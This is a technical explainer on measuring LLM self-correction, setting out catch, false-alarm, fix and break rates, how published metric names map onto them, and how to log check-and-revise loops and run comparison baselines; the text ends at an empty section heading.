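# Measuring the verification step in LLM self-correction: catch rate, false alarms and fix rate

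## The check-and-revise loop and the four rates that describe it

In self-correction, a large language model (LLM) answers a prompt, a second step checks the answer, and a third step rewrites it if the check finds an error, all before the user sees anything. Researchers have tried this on arithmetic, code, factual questions, translation and many other tasks, on the hypothesis that errors are easier to recognise than to avoid. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found that self-correction works well when reliable feedback comes from outside the model. For general tasks, it found no reliable evidence that self-correction works when a prompted model supplies the feedback itself.

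Evaluations often report only the accuracy before and after the check-and-revise step. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that these two totals show only the difference between the number of answers gained and the number lost. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 problems rises from 80.0% to 82.2%. The step may have repaired 22 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or it may have repaired 70 and spoiled 48. Four rates distinguish these cases: how often the check catches a wrong answer, how often it flags a right one (a false alarm), how often revision repairs a caught error, and how often revision breaks a right answer that the check flagged.

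### From first answer to final answer

A model first produces an answer. A verifier, which can be a model call or an ordinary program, then judges whether that answer is right or wrong, and flags it if wrong. If the answer is flagged, a reviser produces a new one, which becomes the final answer. The reviser is a model call, often to the model that answered first. If the answer is not flagged, it is final.

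In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to run this loop within a single response, alternating between "solve" and "verify" passages. A small parser converted each free-form verification into a verdict of "incorrect", which led to another attempt, or "correct", which ended the response. The loop could repeat several times, but the rates are easiest to define for one pass.

Versions of the loop differ mostly in where the verdict comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, the model checks its own answer without new evidence such as search results or test output. Zhang (2026) ran some models this way in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, prompting them to answer KEEP or CHANGE. In what Kamoi and colleagues call cross-model correction, a different model does the check or the revision.

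A program can also act as the verifier. Unit tests, for example, run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected result. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry program that extracts each checkable claim from a model's text, such as a molecular formula, and tests it against reference databases and physical laws. The program's verdicts do not depend on what a language model has memorised, but programs raise false alarms too. When a simple version of the check compared band gaps (an electronic property of materials) with one set of computed values, it flagged 116 answers, of which 107 were correct experimental values, because the computed values are systematically too low.

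Flags also differ in how much information they include. The chemistry program sends the reference value with its flag, which leaves the reviser little to work out, while a bare CHANGE includes nothing to help the reviser correct the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats locating the error as a separate ability, between detecting it and correcting it. The four rates don't measure location separately, so if pointing to the faulty line helps, the benefit will appear as a higher fix rate. A fix rate therefore describes a reviser together with the feedback it receives.

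Some experiments use the answer key to judge whether each answer is correct. By construction, this oracle verifier catches every error and raises no false alarms. Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic because no deployed system has the key. These experiments still give an upper bound on what a better verifier could achieve with the same reviser.

The hardest variant to measure is what Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement, in which a single prompt has the model review its answer and give a final version. The main experiments in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used an even simpler prompt, which repeated the question. In both cases, any checking happens in the same generation as the rewriting, so there is no separate verdict to log. A changed answer is an unreliable substitute for a verdict, because a model can flag an answer as wrong, rework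 the problem and arrive at the same result.

Zhang also distinguishes gates from acceptance policies by the order of their steps. A gate decides whether to revise before any revision exists. An acceptance policy generates a revision for every item and then picks one of the two answers, so its decision can use both answers, while a gate's can use only the first.

### Two tables from one run

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 problems with an answer key, the model gets 800 right and 200 wrong, so its initial accuracy, *p*, is 0.80. The verifier flags 140 of the wrong answers and 120 of the right ones. A confusion matrix, the standard table for scoring a yes-or-no classifier, counts the answers by whether they are correct and whether the verifier flagged them.

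| First answer | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Right | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The reviser then rewrites the 260 flagged answers. It repairs 70 of the 140 wrong ones and breaks 48 of the 120 right ones. The 740 unflagged answers stay the same. The before-and-after table counts answers by whether they were correct before the step and whether they were correct after it.

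| First answer | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Right | 752 | 48 | 800 |
| Total | 822 | 178 | 1,000 |

Each of the 48 is a regression, an item that was right before the step and wrong after it.

Reitich stresses that a before-and-after table and a confusion matrix look alike but measure different things. In a before-and-after table, both entries for an item record whether the system's output is right, judged by the same rule each time. In a confusion matrix, the second entry records what the verifier concluded about the output. A study that collects verdicts but never revises anything can fill in only the confusion matrix, which can't be used to calculate final accuracy.

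Neither table alone gives the fix rate or the break rate. The confusion matrix doesn't include the results of revision. The before-and-after table shows 48 spoiled answers out of 800, but not how many of the 800 went to the reviser.

Different behaviors can also produce the same before-and-after table. In one run that Zhang checked record by record, OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers on a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems both before and after the step, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The main reason was that the run kept 1,301 of the first answers, 869 on an explicit KEEP verdict and 432 by default. A verifier that flagged every answer, paired with a reviser that reproduced every answer, would have produced the same table.

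### The joined table

The remedy is to record all three facts for each item: the first answer (R for right, W for wrong), the verdict (F for flagged, P for passed) and the final answer (R or W again). There are eight possible combinations, and the three letters, in that order, form the code for each row below.

| Code | First answer | Verdict | Final answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| WFR | wrong | flagged | right | 70 |
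| WFW | wrong | flagged | wrong | 70 |
| WPR | wrong | passed | right | 0 |
| WPW | wrong | passed | wrong | 60 |
| RFR | right | flagged | right | 72 |
| RFW | right | flagged | wrong | 48 |
| RPR | right | passed | right | 680 |
| RPW | right | passed | wrong | 0 |

Adding up the rows that differ only in the final answer gives the confusion matrix, and adding up those that differ only in the verdict gives the before-and-after table. Every rate is one sum of row counts divided by another. In the formulas, "all W" means the four rows that begin with W, "all R" the four that begin with R, and "all F" the four with a flag.

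| Rate | Meaning | Cells | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, *h* | share of wrong first answers that the verifier flags | (WFR + WFW) / all W | 140/200 = 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate, *a* | share of right first answers that the verifier flags | (RFR + RFW) / all R | 120/800 = 0.15 |
| Fix rate, *f* | share of flagged wrong answers that are right after revision | WFR / (WFR + WFW) | 70/140 = 0.50 |
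| Break rate, *b* | share of flagged right answers that are wrong after revision | RFW / (RFR + RFW) | 48/120 = 0.40 |
| Correction rate, *c* | share of all wrong first answers that end right | (WFR + WPR) / all W | 70/200 = 0.35 |
| Corruption rate, *g* | share of all right first answers that end wrong | (RFW + RPW) / all R | 48/800 = 0.06 |
| Flag precision | share of flagged answers that are in fact wrong | (WFR + WFW) / all F | 140/260 = 0.54 |

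The first four rows are the four rates. Catch rate and false-alarm rate describe the verifier, and fix rate and break rate describe the reviser. The correction and corruption rates describe the whole check-and-revise step. Together with initial accuracy, they determine the change in accuracy.

When the system leaves unflagged answers unchanged, the cells WPR and RPW are empty and the whole-step rates are products: *c* = *h* × *f*, here 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, and *g* = *a* × *b*, here 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06. A wrong answer ends right only if the verifier catches it and the reviser repairs it. Many pairs of *h* and *f* give the same *c*. For example, a verifier that flags only 40% of errors, with a reviser that repairs 87.5% of those, also corrects 35% of the wrong answers. A developer with that system should work on the verifier first.

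A model may change an answer even when it has not flagged it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed a model its own answer to a trivia question, asked for a yes-or-no verdict, and then prompted for a second answer regardless of the verdict. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed. It had endorsed 68% of its wrong answers, so it changed about 18% of all wrong answers without a flag and 31% with one. In such a design, *c* has an extra term, (1 − *h*) times the share of unflagged wrong answers that end right, and the corruption rate gains a matching term. To make the products hold, an engineer has to write code that discards any second answer to an unflagged item.

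The rates count only whether an answer is correct, regardless of whether its text changed. The 70 items in WFW may include answers the reviser left unchanged and answers it changed from one wrong value to another. The 72 items in RFR stayed correct after a false alarm, either because the reviser kept the original answer or because it reached the same answer again.

Unlike the other verifier rates, flag precision depends on the model's initial accuracy, because its denominator includes both right and wrong answers. Suppose the verifier's catch rate is still 0.70 and its false-alarm rate 0.15, but the model is right 95% of the time. Of every 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and the verifier flags 35 of them. It also flags about 142 of the 950 right answers, so precision is only 20%. With a model that is right half the time, the same two rates give a precision of 82%. A paper that reports precision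 without initial accuracy therefore gives readers little information about the verifier.

A ratio is also undefined when its denominator is zero. If a model gets every problem right, there are no wrong answers to catch or correct, so *h*, *f* and *c* are undefined. If a verifier never flags an answer, *f*, *b* and flag precision are undefined, which is different from being zero.

### Fixed out of how many?

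The most common mistake in reading published figures is assuming the wrong denominator for "fix rate" or its synonyms. In the example, the 70 repairs are 50% of the flagged wrong answers but 35% of all wrong answers. Published papers use both denominators. Polat and colleagues report "repair success" as a share of flagged wrong claims, while *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines "Correction Rate" as the share of all incorrect responses that the method corrects.

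A reader who takes the 35% for a fix rate will underestimate the reviser. Multiplying it by the catch rate also counts the verifier's misses twice, since 0.70 × 0.35 gives 49 repaired answers when there were 70. The same mistake is possible with damage. The 48 broken answers are 40% of the flagged right answers but only 6% of all right answers, so using the 6% to judge the reviser can make it look almost harmless.

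Some papers divide by every item in the test. Zhang does this in a chart that compares prompts but uses conditional rates elsewhere in the same paper, and a caption states the difference. In the example, helpful changes are then 7.0% of all items and harmful changes are 4.8%. Rates calculated this way can be subtracted to get the change in accuracy, here 2.2 percentage points, but the conditional rates, 35% and 6%, cannot.

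Sometimes the denominator is ambiguous. Polat and colleagues report that 46% of regenerated flagged cells became correct, using a detector that flagged unstable answers without supplying a reference value. The detector flagged many correct values on at least one model, and it is unclear whether the 46% includes values that were already correct before regeneration. In the example of 1,000 problems, counting only the flagged answers that were wrong would give 70 of 140, or 50%, while counting all flagged answers would give 142 of 260, or 55%. The gap would widen with more false alarms and a reviser that breaks fewer correct answers.

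### Which verdict is the positive one

The second trap is that "positive" can mean opposite things. If a verifier looks for errors, a flag is a positive result, as in a medical test that finds something. A false positive is then a flag on a right answer, and a false negative is a missed error. Many papers instead treat the verifier as a predictor of correctness, which makes a right answer the positive class and swaps "positive" and "negative" in every label.

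| What happened | Flag as positive | Right answer as positive | Items |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Wrong answer, flagged | true positive | true negative | 140 |
| Wrong answer, passed | false negative (missed error) | false positive | 60 |
| Right answer, flagged | false positive (false alarm) | false negative | 120 |
| Right answer, passed | true negative | true positive | 680 |

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 87% for one 70-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. A "positive" here is an answer that the verifier passes, so the figure means that it passed 100 of 115 wrong answers. It also passed all 385 right ones. It flagged only the other 15 wrong answers, which gives a catch rate of 0.13 and a false-alarm rate of zero. A reader who took "positive" to mean a flagged answer would wrongly conclude that the verifier flags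 nearly every right answer.

*Verification Mirage* (2026), which uses questions about medical images, follows the same convention, so its false positives are wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Kumaran and colleagues follow it too, with terms from signal detection theory, the psychology of telling signals from noise. They call a right answer that the model endorses a "hit" and a wrong answer that it endorses a "false alarm", which is close to the opposite of a false alarm in the sense of *a*. Their model endorsed 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, so *a* = 0.02 and *h* = 0.32.

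*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses the other convention. Its recall is the fraction of incorrect responses that the model flags, which is *h*. Its specificity is the fraction of correct responses preserved. Because specificity scores the model's verdicts, "preserved" has to mean left unflagged, so specificity is 1 − *a*, or 85% in the example. A reader could mistake it for the fraction of correct responses that are still correct at the end of the loop, which is 1 − *g*, or 94%.

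"Precision" also has two meanings. The "Correct Precision" of Ma and colleagues is the share of passed answers that are right, which in the example is 680 of 740, or 92%. Flag precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 54% for the same verifier on the same answers. A 92% in one paper and a 54% in another may therefore be different measures of equally good verifiers. It is safest to ignore the label and find the denominator. A rate over wrong answers is *h* or 1 − *h*, a rate over right answers is *a* or 1 − *a*, and the context usually shows which.

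### Published names

Most studies of self-correction measure the whole step, and the correction and corruption rates go by many names. According to Reitich, the Error Correction Rate and Error Introduction Rate of Liu and Meng (2026) are the same as *c* and *g*. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) defines, for each individual question, the probability that a right answer stays right and the probability that a wrong one becomes right.

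| Published name | Where | Equivalent | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rate; corruption rate | Reitich | *c*; *g* | exact |
| Error Correction Rate; Error Introduction Rate | Liu and Meng | *c*; *g* | exact, on Reitich's account |
| Recovery rate; harm rate | Zhang | *c*; *g* | exact |
| Incorrect-to-correct rate; correct-to-incorrect rate | Ma and colleagues | *c*; *g* | exact, from first attempt to last |
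| Critique Score; Confidence Level | Yang and colleagues | *c*; 1 − *g* | exact |
| Probabilities for a single question | *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* | *c*; 1 − *g*, per question | only with each question's initial accuracy |
| Correction Rate; Misjudgment Rate | Tie and colleagues | *c*; probably *g* | uncertain for the second |
| Detection recall; repair success; false-positive rate; regeneration-break rate | Polat and colleagues | *h*; *f*; *a*; *b* | same algebra, different unit and run |

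Confidence Level is the chance that an answer is right after the step given that it was right before, so subtracting it from one gives the chance that the step turns a right answer wrong. Yang and colleagues define both their scores as probabilities over repeated sampling. With one sample per question, the estimates are ratios of counts in the before-and-after table.

*c* and *g* are weighted averages of their per-question probabilities. The weight is each question's chance of a wrong first answer for *c*, and its chance of a right first answer for *g*. A plain average over questions would not give *c*, because a question that the model nearly always gets right supplies few wrong answers and should count for little in the correction rate.

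Tie and colleagues define their two rates in words. The Correction Rate is clear, but the Misjudgment Rate is ambiguous. It is the proportion of correct responses "misjudged to be corrected wrongly", which most naturally means right answers that end wrong (*g*), though "misjudged" on its own would suggest *a*. In the example, *g* is 6% and *a* is 15%.

Ma and colleagues also publish an Error Recall, which has the same form as *h*. It pools verdicts on every attempt in a response, while their incorrect-to-correct rate compares only the first attempt with the last, so dividing that rate by Error Recall would not give an accurate fix rate.

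Polat and colleagues come closest to measuring the full set, reporting a version of all four rates for one loop. They count individual claims within an answer, and only those that the model committed to and that they could grade. Their detection recall takes wrong claims from a baseline run and flags from a separate run with the verifier on, where the model may reword or omit the claim. Their "offline" recall, for which the verifier scores the frozen baseline text, is closer to *h*, which describes the verdict on a given first answer. They found that recall was systematically lower in the loop than offline.

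The names for *c* and *g* therefore convert into one another with little loss. The four rates can't be calculated from *c* and *g* alone, because a before-and-after table doesn't record the verifier's verdicts, but *c* and *g* do set lower bounds on them. As long as unflagged answers stand, *c* is the product of *h* and *f*, and since neither can exceed 1, both must be at least *c*. A published correction rate of 0.35 means that the verifier caught at least 35% of the errors and the reviser fixed at least 35% of those caught. Likewise, *a* and *b* must each be at least *g*. If the same paper reports a catch rate of 0.70 for the same first answers, the fix rate is 0.35/0.70 = 0.50. If the catch rate comes from a test of the verifier on other answers, the quotient is only a guess.

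## How to log a verification step from first answer to final answer

The four rates come from a paired log, which records for each item whether the first answer was right, what verdict the verifier gave and whether the final answer was right. Most logging mistakes are in details such as how a parser treats a missing verdict, and they are hard to find from the percentages alone.

### The order of the work

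1. Choose the items and write down the success rule, a yes-or-no test such as an exact match with the answer key or a pass on fixed unit tests. Settle the rule before looking at any output.
2. Generate the first answers and freeze them. Save each with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, so that every later run can confirm it started from the same text.
3. Run the verifier on every first answer, right or wrong, with no access to the key. Save its raw output as well as the parsed verdict.
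4. Run the reviser on the flagged answers and save what it produces, even if the system later discards it.
5. Score the first and final answers by the same rule, with the same version of the scoring code.
6. Write one row per item, including the items on which a call failed.

The first answers should come from the best available prompt, because Kamoi and colleagues found that a weak first prompt inflates the apparent gain from correction. In some of the tasks used to test Self-Refine, a self-correction method, the worked examples in the first prompt had wrong labels, while the correction prompt had proper instructions. A high fix rate in such a test is partly a result of the poor first prompt.

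Freezing the answers lets an engineer compare two versions of the step item by item. Reitich took 357 programs that passed their unit tests and asked the model that wrote them to revise each one twice, once from the draft alone and once with extra material from another model. The first version broke 28 programs and the second broke 100. Because both started from the same programs, Reitich could also count the disagreements: 83 programs broke only with the extra material and 11 only without it. With fresh programs for each version, differences between the starting programs would have blurred the comparison. (All 357 programs were right at the start, so this design can measure damage but not repair.)

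The conversation history also needs to be held constant. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution (2026)* describes a test that asked the model to reconsider in the same session as its first response. The recovery rate therefore depends on both the wording of the request and the retained conversation, and only a control run in a new session would separate their effects. Either design is legitimate, but the log should record whether the verifier and reviser saw the whole conversation or only the question and answer.

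### What goes in a row

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Item | identifier, plus topic or difficulty group |
| First answer | full text, extracted answer, hash |
| First answer correct | 1 or 0 under the success rule |
| Verdict | flag, pass or none, with the raw text |
| Confidence | the verifier's score, if it gives one |
| Critique | the exact feedback sent to the reviser |
| Revised answer | whatever the reviser produced |
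| Final answer | the answer the system applied, and 1 or 0 for its correctness |
| Parse status | for each output: parsed, retried, unparseable, empty or cut off |
| Tokens | input and output, for each call |
| Versions | models, prompts, temperature, parser, success rule |

The revised answer and the final answer need separate fields because the system may not apply what the reviser wrote. Zhang scored both for Qwen2.5-32B on the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. The first answers were right 37.9% of the time and the final answers 37.1%, but the revised answers, scored directly from the second outputs, were right 0.0% of the time. A study that logged only one of these fields could report either almost no harm or a complete loss of accuracy, depending on which one it logged.

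The rates then take a few lines of pseudocode, in which `|X|` is the number of rows in X.

```
W  = rows where first_correct = 0
R  = rows where first_correct = 1
WF = rows in W where verdict = "flag"
RF = rows in R where verdict = "flag"
```

p = |R|  / |all rows|
h = |WF| / |W|
a = |RF| / |R|
f = |rows in WF where final_correct = 1| / |WF|
b = |rows in RF where final_correct = 0| / |RF|
c = |rows in W  where final_correct = 1| / |W|
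g = |rows in R  where final_correct = 0| / |R|

if a denominator is 0, report "undefined"
if verdict is not "flag", check final_answer = first_answer
```

The last line detects systems that return a second answer without flagging the first. If this check fails for any row, *c* and *g* are still correct, but *c* no longer equals *h* × *f* and *g* no longer equals *a* × *b*.

### Reitich's conditions for a valid pair

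Reitich sets four conditions for a paired audit, the comparison of success before and after a step:

- The audit must observe the same items before and after.
- Both observations must use one common yes-or-no rule. It can be a test suite or a fixed constraint, so a unique reference answer isn't necessary.
- The auditor must specify the operation, including the model, instruction, decoding settings and required output. The rates also depend on the inputs that the operation receives.
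- Both entries must record the same property, which is whether the system's output is successful at that point.

The last condition rules out scoring a verdict as if it were a revised answer. Suppose the first answer is 96, the correct answer is 80, and the verifier replies "incorrect". The verdict is right, but the system still has no correct answer to give the user, so entering a 1 in the "after" column would count the error as fixed when it wasn't.

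In the running example of 1,000 problems, this mistake would be easy to miss. The verifier's verdicts are right for 820 problems (140 flagged errors and 680 passed right answers) and the final answers are right for 822, but the two counts are close only by coincidence. If the reviser repaired nothing and broke the same 48 answers, the verdicts would still be right 82.0% of the time, while final accuracy would fall to 75.2%.

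A combined "verify and fix" call meets the condition because its output is an answer. In one of Reitich's experiments, Qwen 2.5 kept the incoming answers it accepted and replaced those it judged wrong. Such a call yields *c* and *g* directly, but to get the four rates, an engineer must also make it output its verdict in a form that a parser can read.

### Comparison runs

The four rates describe the loop but don't measure what each part contributes. To measure that, an engineer runs variants of the loop on the same frozen answers and compares their results with the real loop's.

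| Run | What happens | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | every first answer stands | the value of the whole step |
| Revise all | every answer goes to the reviser | the value of selecting answers to revise |
| Oracle verifier | the answer key decides what to flag | the cost of imperfect verdicts |
| Random flags | the same number of flags, placed at random | whether the verifier selects better than chance |
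| Fresh attempt | flagged items get the original prompt again | the value of the first answer, verdict and critique to the reviser |

Keep-all needs no extra run, since its accuracy is *p*. Many evaluations compare against only this baseline, and so attribute the reviser's gains to the verifier. Zhang reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.4% on the mathematics problems when the system kept every first answer, 43.0% when it revised every answer, and 43.6% when a learned gate chose which to revise. The gated system gained 26.2 points over keep-all, of which selection contributed only 0.6.

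The oracle run needs careful interpretation because it cannot damage a right answer. Reitich reworked results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 for GPT-4 on 200 problems. When the answer key was used to select which answers to revise, the number of right answers rose from 191 to 195. None of the 191 went to the reviser, so the gain came from repairing exactly four of the nine wrong answers. When the same model had to judge its own answers, the total fell to 183, which is 12 below the upper bound set by the oracle run.

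Flagging the same number of answers at random tests how well the verifier chooses which answers to revise. In the running example, 260 random flags would fall on about 52 wrong answers and 208 right ones. If the fix rate stayed at 50% and the break rate at 40%, the step would fix 26 answers and break 83, a net loss of 57, compared with a net gain of 22 for the real verifier. An engineer who has already run the reviser on every item can estimate this baseline without new model calls, because flagging a random 26% of items produces, on average, 26% of the change from revising everything, provided the reviser receives the same input in both runs.

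The fresh attempt is the comparison that studies most often omit. Models usually sample their outputs with some randomness, so a second try at a failed problem sometimes succeeds by luck. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this on 378 programming tasks with three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model. After a failed program, the model received one of four prompts:

- the original task again, with no mention of the failure ("blind resampling")
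- the task with the failed program and a bare notice that it was incorrect, which served as a placebo
- the task with the failed program and the actual test output
- the task with the failed program, the test output and an instruction to diagnose the fault in prose first

With up to eight retries, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) improved from 56.6% to 68.8% with test feedback and to 74.9% with blind resampling. It also reached 68.8% with the bare notice, so the information in the test output added nothing measurable. Verma attributes the shortfall against blind resampling to anchoring. When the failed program was in the prompt, the models wrote a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% with blind resampling. At 7 billion parameters, the differences between prompts were not statistically significant, and across two model families the shortfall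 shrank as first attempts improved.

Verma's figures apply only to the fix rate. The model retried only when its program failed the same tests that scored the result, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. The tests therefore acted as an oracle verifier, and a retry could never turn a correct program into a wrong one. The models were also small, and all the tasks asked for short functions. Still, a second experiment on small code models, in *Falsification, Not Exposure (2026)*, had a similar result. Giving the model facts from running the code offset the harm of showing it its failed program, but did no better than blind resampling with an equal output budget.

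To apply this to a log, an engineer sends each flagged item's original prompt to the model again, with the reviser's temperature and a similar token limit. Suppose these fresh attempts solve 45 of the 140 flagged wrong answers in the running example. The reviser repaired 70, which is 25 more than a plain retry. The 120 flagged right answers need fresh attempts too, because a retry can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The temperature must be above zero, since Verma found that a model without randomness returned the same program every time.

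### Why a fix rate from an oracle run may not carry over

An oracle verifier sends every wrong answer to the reviser, while a real verifier sends only the ones it catches, which may be easier or harder to repair than average. Suppose 100 of the 200 wrong answers are slips, of which the reviser repairs 80%, and 100 are misunderstandings, of which it repairs 10%. The fix rate in the oracle run is then 45%.

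A verifier that catches 90% of the slips and 30% of the misunderstandings has a catch rate of 60%. The reviser repairs 75 of the 120 caught errors, a fix rate of 62.5%. A verifier that catches 30% of the slips and 90% of the misunderstandings also has a catch rate of 60%, but the reviser repairs only 33 of the 120 caught errors, a fix rate of 27.5%. Multiplying the catch rate by the oracle's fix rate would wrongly predict 54 repairs in both cases.

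The mix of errors may also change with the model. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* hypothesizes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. If so, measuring on a weaker model's errors will overestimate the fix rate for a stronger model.

A revise-all run helps only partly. It shows what the reviser does with the 80 errors that each of these verifiers missed, so an engineer can calculate separate fix rates for caught and missed errors. But the verifier wrote no useful critique of those 80 answers, so the reviser has poorer input than it would get from a verifier that had caught the errors.

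The reviser prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help? (2026)*, for example, always includes a critique and instructs the model to fix any errors that the critique found and otherwise to "maintain the original logic". If every answer went through this prompt, a reviser that followed it would leave alone most of the errors that the critique missed, and those errors would look impossible to fix. An engineer could instead tell the reviser that every answer is wrong, which would make the inputs uniform but test a different operation from the one in use. The reliable way to learn the fix rate for a new verifier is to run the loop with that verifier.

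### Missing verdicts and cut-off answers

Some calls will return output the parser can't read, and the code has to handle it somehow. Zhang's OLMo-3-7B run, in which accuracy stayed the same, shows how much can depend on that choice. Of the first answers that the system kept, a third had no explicit KEEP. For another 18 items, it applied the second output directly. Many items therefore had no readable judgement, but a reader who saw only the accuracy figures could conclude that the model was consistently satisfied with its answers.

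The verdict field needs a third value, "none", for unreadable verdicts. Logging them as passes lowers both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose a verifier flags 70% of wrong answers when its verdict is readable, but a third of its verdicts are unreadable. If those count as passes, the catch rate is 47%. That is the rate to expect from the whole system, but a better output format would probably be an easy way to raise it towards 70%.

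A readable flag may also fail to produce a completed change. In the Qwen2.5-32B run, Zhang counted 586 KEEP outputs, 69 CHANGE outputs and 664 failed changes. If a failed change is a flag without a usable replacement, as the name suggests, the verifier flagged 56% of the answers. A log that stored only completed changes would show a flag rate of 5%.

Unreadable first answers can distort the fix rate. Zhang scores them as wrong and keeps them in the denominator, which is sensible because a user would have received no usable answer. But if the first output contains the right number in the wrong format, a second pass that only corrects the format counts as a repair. This may matter in Zhang's data, where Llama-3.1-70B at first scored only 35% on the grade-school problems and Qwen2.5-72B 41%. Those scores are surprisingly low for models of that size and may reflect output limits or answer extraction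 more than arithmetic. If each row records whether the first answer could be parsed, an engineer can recalculate the fix rate for readable first answers only.

Truncation can also look like correction. Zhang gave Phi-4-reasoning-plus 1,024 tokens for its reasoning and then asked for a short final answer. Of the 1,319 reasoning traces, 650 hit the limit before finishing on the first pass and 546 on the second. Nearly all the outputs still contained a readable answer, so parsing errors would not have revealed the truncation. The number of right answers barely changed, from 1,220 to 1,216. Some of the individual changes may have come from the extra room to reason rather than from checking the first answer. Zhang therefore limits the result to reasoning under a fixed budget.

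Verma found and corrected four faults before they reached the results. The code extractor stripped leading indentation, which breaks Python programs. The harness produced scored records for a model that was unavailable. A token limit affected one condition but not another, and retries without randomness returned identical programs. Each fault would have produced a plausible number. Reading 20 or 30 complete rows by hand, from the first prompt to the final score, takes little effort and can catch faults like these.

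### When the labels are wrong

A final answer can be right even when the reasoning is faulty, for example because two errors cancel out or the model guesses correctly. If the verifier flags such an answer because of a bad step, the flag counts as a false alarm when only the final answer is graded, but as a catch when every step must be valid. The success rule therefore has to match what the user needs. The final value may be enough for a numerical answer, but it isn't for a proof or a medical explanation. Reading a sample of the false alarms gives an estimate of how many point to real faults.

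Plain labelling errors also distort the rates. If a share *e* of the answers labelled right are really wrong, and the verifier catches these as often as other errors, the false-alarm rate in the log is

measured *a* = (1 − *e*) × true *a* + *e* × *h*.

If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, the catch rate is 80% and 2% of the answers labeled right are actually wrong, the log will show a false-alarm rate of 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 80% = 6.5%. About a quarter of the recorded false alarms are real catches. This distortion grows as the verifier improves. If the mistake is in the answer key, a reviser that corrects one of these answers will also appear to have broken it.

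Errors in the answer key lower the measured catch rate more when the model is accurate, because mislabelled answers then make up a larger share of the items marked wrong. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 items and the key is wrong on 10 items at random. The key will then mark about 10 right answers wrong, alongside the 50 real errors. A verifier that catches 80% of real errors and raises false alarms on 5% of right answers will appear to catch only about 68%. Before reporting a low catch rate for a strong model, an engineer should check by hand whether the key is right on the unflagged "errors", which takes an afternoon when about 60 items are marked wrong.

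When the success rule needs interpretation, studies often use another language model as the scorer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared one such judge's scores with those of two others on 238 samples, and all three agreed on 95.0%. That agreement is good for measuring large effects, but with a false-alarm rate of around 5%, there could be as many disputed cases as false alarms.

### Planted errors and natural ones

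Accurate models supply few wrong answers, so researchers often plant errors. Planting also lets them present exactly the same mistake in different ways. Tsui placed errors either in the model's own response or in the user's message and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportion of this success that disappears when the error is in the model's own response:

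blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's response) / (success with the error in the user's message).

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. On one set of math problems with planted errors, the models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18.3% when it was in their own response.

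A blind spot of 64.5% doesn't imply a catch rate of 35.5%. Tsui scored the final answer, so each success required the model to notice the error and repair it, which makes the measure closer to *c* than to *h*. The blind spot is also relative to the model's success rate with the user's errors, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time with those and 5% with its own has a blind spot of only 50%, even though it corrects few errors of either kind.

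Planted errors also seem much easier than natural ones. With the error in the user's message, average success was 91.0% for trivial planted mistakes, 88.1% for errors that GPT-4.1 wrote into worked solutions, and 62.0% for genuine errors from other models' solutions. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as though the errors came from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because the problems differed between these tests and the natural errors were by definition ones that the model had already let stand, but the gap is too large to ignore.

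Training results also suggest that planted and natural errors differ. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise and correct planted errors in chains of reasoning. The skill transferred poorly to the models' own errors, even when the planted ones covered similar types. Some models caught their own error and then repeated it. A paired log would record this as a flagged wrong answer that stays wrong.

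Whether a model corrects an error can depend on who appears to have written it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept a wrong claim identical to the byte and changed only whether it was labelled as the model's own thoughts, a user message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. Moving the claim out of the model's own thoughts raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points, with significant increases in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of the wrong arithmetic claims in its own thoughts and 87% of those in the memory block.

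Each combination had only 30 items, so the size of any single increase is uncertain. Chen and colleagues also counted a success only when the model named and rejected the claim. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, so the relabelling improved error flagging more than it improved the answers. A paired log should therefore store the exact message format in which the verifier saw the answer. An engineer who changes the label to raise the catch rate should also test the new format on right answers, since it might raise the false-alarm rate.

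Planted errors are useful for finding out why a verifier misses mistakes, or for testing a change with little effort. But the rates used to decide on deployment should come from the model's own errors.

### What an agent's trace must add

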